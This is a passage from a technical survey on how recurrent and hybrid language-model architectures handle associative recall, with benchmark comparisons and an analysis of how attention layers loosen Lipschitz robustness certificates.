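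| Softmax attention | enough for vanishing error, with two layers and a width on the order of $\log R$ |

A recurrence with sigmoid gates therefore needs a state that grows almost in proportion to $R$. Going from a thousand keys to a million roughly doubles the width that softmax attention needs, but multiplies the lower bound on the size of the recurrent state by about 500.

Models with fixed or affine transitions fail, likely because their answer is a polynomial in the newest key with too few coefficients. The model's depth limits the polynomial's degree. For example, a quadratic function of a key with ten entries has 66 coefficients, too few to choose independently among 1,000 stored items, however many numbers the state holds. A sigmoid or a softmax is not a polynomial, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

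The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. With 32 keys, a two-layer Mamba-2 with fixed transitions and a two-layer transformer without the softmax both stayed far below the optimum, while the complete versions of both did much better. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width the transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew quickly.

The theorem covers models without feedforward networks between the layers, so its implications for L2RU or LipSSM have to be inferred. A time-invariant core could hold the last $2R-1$ tokens in delay lines, and a wide enough network could compare the new key with all of them. The state would then grow with $R$, as it does with sigmoid gates. A core that passes a window of $T$ tokens to the network at every step also has a gain of $\sqrt T$, or 8 for 64 tokens, because each input appears in $T$ outputs.

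Feedforward layers of ordinary size also don't seem to make up for a missing softmax, since the transformer that failed still had them. So the cores that are easiest to certify are probably also the worst at looking things up by content. The known remedies, selection and softmax attention, have no Lipschitz bound unless token size is limited.

### Failures that training can repair

Complete architectures differ in many ways at once, so Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, built small recurrent layers that differ in one ingredient at a time. Each had a state of 1,024 numbers and about 29,000 parameters. The input listed 32 key-value pairs, and the model had to fill in the values for keys that appeared again. The best strategy that ignores which value belongs to which key scores about 7%.

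A short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, improved recall the most. It raised the recall of a Mamba-2 layer from 15% to 59%. It also raised the recall of a layer that erases the old value under a key before writing a new one, from 52% to 98%. The type of recurrence mattered much less. Erasing by key added 26 percentage points to a layer without the convolution and 3 points to a layer with it.

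Some of this reflects how easily the layers train. With a better learning rate, the erasing layer reached 87% without a convolution, but the Mamba-2 layer never got above 17%.

The convolution, which helped recall most, is linear and time-invariant, so methods such as LipKernel can easily bound its Lipschitz constant. A model that runs step by step must also store the last three inputs, or 96 numbers at this width, which the matched budget leaves out. All the recurrences compared depended on the input, so the experiment does not show how well a fixed recurrence would do with the same convolution.

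Boesch and Wee then gave two-layer models only 4 pairs, followed by distractors and then one question. Every recurrent model scored at chance, about 2%, even on inputs of 64 tokens. Attention scored 100%. Capacity cannot explain the failure, since one of these recurrent designs had just stored 32 pairs almost perfectly.

The same architecture could reach 100% accuracy when the distance between the pairs and the question varied during training, but it did so unreliably. With varied distances, 7 of 10 training runs learned the task, compared with 1 of 10 runs that had a fixed distance and more questions per input. For inputs of 512 tokens, a schedule that lengthened the distance at a fixed pace failed in all 6 runs, while one that lengthened it only when the model was accurate succeeded in all 6. Boesch and Wee report that the second schedule also worked when they converted attention models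 of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters into recurrent ones, but the converted models recalled only the tokens they had seen in this training and scored at chance on other tokens.

These results make it harder to interpret a recurrent model that scores at chance. In *Echo*, Sridhar and Johansen (2026) report that a Mamba-2 model stays near 3% on recall tasks where their fixed-memory layer reaches 100%, including one with 32 pairs followed by 4,096 distractor tokens. Their layer keeps running sums of products of keys and values and solves a small regression problem to answer each question. Its keys have 56 dimensions, enough to keep 32 pairs apart if the layer learns to give distractors small keys. The result shows that a fixed-size memory is sufficient at this load, but it does not rule out that Mamba-2 could have learned the task with a better training schedule.

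Forgetting too quickly also gets in the way of learning. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, analyse a model that sees a list of labelled vectors, then sees one of them again and must return its label from the list. The labels are mostly the same in every list, so the model can also do fairly well by memorizing them in its weights. Let $\alpha$ be the factor by which the relevant entry has decayed when the question arrives, $P$ the number of different vectors and $\varepsilon$ the chance that a label in the list is flipped. At the start of training, recall improves faster than memorization only if $\alpha$ is above roughly

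$$\sqrt{\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{P}}$$

With 100 vectors and 10% of labels flipped, the threshold for $\alpha$, the fraction of an entry left in the state, is 0.09. If the state keeps 90% of its value per step, entries more than 22 steps back fall below this threshold. The model then memorizes before it learns recall, and the time to learn recall is proportional to $1/(\alpha\ln(1/\alpha))$. Moving the entry from 50 to 100 steps back makes this time almost 100 times as long.

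Slow forgetting also causes recall errors, because every stored entry interferes with the others. Without decay, the error rate for 64-dimensional vectors is about 16% with 64 distractors and 46% with 6,400, which is close to guessing. With decay, the model can handle inputs of any length, but only if the relevant entry is recent.

The decay rate in this theory does not depend on the input, so the analysis is also relevant to time-invariant cores. A gain limit probably makes recall harder for them to learn. A slowly decaying state must then have small input weights, so the training signal for recall is weak from the start.

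Tong and colleagues also tested Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters on choosing the right software tool from a list. They changed how fast the models forget, then did the final stage of training on lists of up to 24 tools. The slower-forgetting models were moderately more accurate and less often called tools that were not on the list. On lists longer than those in training, every Mamba version held up better than a transformer with 2 billion parameters.

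Selection has a further problem, which *Beyond State Capacity* traced in two large Mamba-2 models. The models read a question, then a phone book, and had to give one number. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. The researchers then copied the timescales at only the ten digits of the right number from a run with this word into a run without it, and accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the word. Scaling up the timescales at those digits made the model nearly perfect, and scaling them down brought accuracy close to zero.

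The state and the selection mechanism are therefore both capable of supporting recall, but the information needed for selection arrives too late. Each layer computes its timescales from the current token's representation alone. Without the flag, that representation took about ten layers to clearly identify the entry as the one in question, and the timescales reflected this only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that matter for storing the number had already processed it. The experiment also shows that the output depends strongly on a few timescales, and any useful certificate for such a model would have to account for this.

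### Recurrent and hybrid language models

On ordinary language tests, recurrent models of moderate size have caught up with transformers. Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens. Over seven tests, the transformer averaged 55.4%, Mamba-2 55.7% and Mamba-3 56.4%. A version of Mamba-3 that reads and writes four vectors per step reached 57.6%. *Beyond State Capacity* reports that no Mamba-3 models are known beyond this research scale, so it is unclear whether the lead would hold in a much larger model.

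Recall is different. Lahoti and colleagues tested the same models on answering questions from texts of up to 2,000 tokens. SWDE and FDA test the extraction of facts from semi-structured or unstructured documents, and SQuAD and TriviaQA test question answering. The hybrid models have one attention layer for every five recurrent layers.

| Model | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
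| Transformer | 48.9% | 58.4% | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7% | 23.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5% | 23.4% | 40.1% | 64.5% |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 58.2% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 66.1% |
| Hybrid with Mamba-3 | 58.5% | 65.9% | 47.0% | 64.8% |

The pure recurrent models in the table come close to the transformer on TriviaQA, where general knowledge can help, but score less than half as high as it does on FDA. This version of Mamba-3 is no better than Mamba-2 at document extraction. The version that reads and writes four vectors per step does better, with 36.3% on SWDE and 29.3% on FDA, but is still far behind the transformer. Both hybrids, which include a few attention layers, beat the transformer on SWDE and FDA.

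*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) examined how much attention a hybrid needs, using models of 150 to 160 million parameters. In one task the model sees up to 100 tokens, then two of them again as a cue, and must reproduce the three tokens that originally followed those two. Hybrids learned this from about a tenth of the examples that pure recurrent models needed, and the better hybrids also learned it faster than a transformer. One transformer block after every four Mamba blocks was enough for a large improvement. Hybrids trained on inputs of up to 100 tokens stayed nearly perfect on longer inputs until these were about ten times as long.

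Attention helped less when the model had to report the position of a given token in a 200-token sequence. The transformer learned this from about 7 million examples and the hybrids from about 12 million. Pure Mamba models had not learned it after 20 million, even with the largest states. They answered correctly for tokens near the beginning and end of the sequence long before they did for those in the middle.

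Recurrent models also have advantages over transformers. When Lahoti and colleagues doubled the input length, taking it past the training length, the transformer's score on finding one fact in a long text fell from 100% to 0, while Mamba-3 still scored 88%. The transformer's method of encoding positions may explain the drop. Mamba-3 also scored 98.5% on modular arithmetic without brackets, against 47.8% for Mamba-2. A transformer of about a billion parameters took seven times as long as Mamba-3 to process and generate 16,384 tokens, although the two were equally fast at 512 tokens.

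Transformers are still the standard architecture for large language models, and large models with recurrent layers usually keep some attention. Lahoti and colleagues write that recent large hybrids, from NVIDIA and Tencent among others, match pure transformers and are much more efficient. Zhou notes that one NVIDIA family replaces 92% of its attention layers with Mamba-2 layers.

None of these language models has a prescribed gain. Among the certified recurrent models described earlier, only Thapliyal's small toxic-comment classifier processes text.

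### What one attention layer does to a certificate

A recurrent model uses a fixed amount of memory, but adding one attention layer makes that memory grow with the length of the input. At the width of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, standard attention stores 8,192 numbers per token, so after 128 tokens the attention layer holds as many numbers as the state of one Mamba-2 layer.

The certificate changes too. Attention has no Lipschitz bound unless something limits the size of the tokens. The normalization in front of it can do that, but the bound then depends on how sharply the layer can focus. Suppose that it has to pick out one of 1,000 tokens, all of length 1, and that the wrong ones match the cue with a cosine of 1/3. For the right token to get 90% of the weight, its score must exceed the others by

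$$\ln(9\times999)\approx9.1$$

The matrix that computes the scores then needs a norm of about 13.7. With these values, Castin and colleagues' bound for attention is about 1,500.

Recall itself requires much less sensitivity, at most 1.6 for one answer when the cues are well separated. Some of the difference is real, because an attention layer can copy one token to all 1,000 positions, which gives a sensitivity of about 32. The rest comes from the steepness of this search method and looseness in the bound.

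If the recurrent layers of a hybrid have a combined bound of 10, one such attention layer raises the bound to 15,000. The certified radius of an answer with a margin of 3 would then fall from 0.21 to 0.00014. Four attention layers, the number in a 24-layer hybrid with the five-to-one ratio, would multiply the bound by about $5\times10^{12}$. A hybrid that must be certified should therefore have as few attention layers as possible.

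One compromise is to replace ordinary attention with attention over a fixed window of the $w$ most recent tokens. A token can then influence at most $w$ outputs, so copying contributes a factor of at most $\sqrt w$ regardless of input length. The model's memory also stays fixed. But Zhou points out that such a hybrid can retrieve tokens exactly only within the window and must rely on the recurrent state for anything older.

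The capped attention of Newhouse and colleagues has a Lipschitz bound of 1 at any sequence length, but it bounds the largest change in any token, while L2RU and LipSSM bound the energy of the change over the whole sequence. Converting from the first norm to the second can loosen the bound by a factor of $\sqrt n$ over $n$ tokens. A designer could avoid the conversion by bounding the sum of the absolute values of each core's impulse response, but the formulas of L2RU and LipSSM do not control that sum directly. Capped attention would also be a poor choice for recall, since it can hardly focus on any one token.
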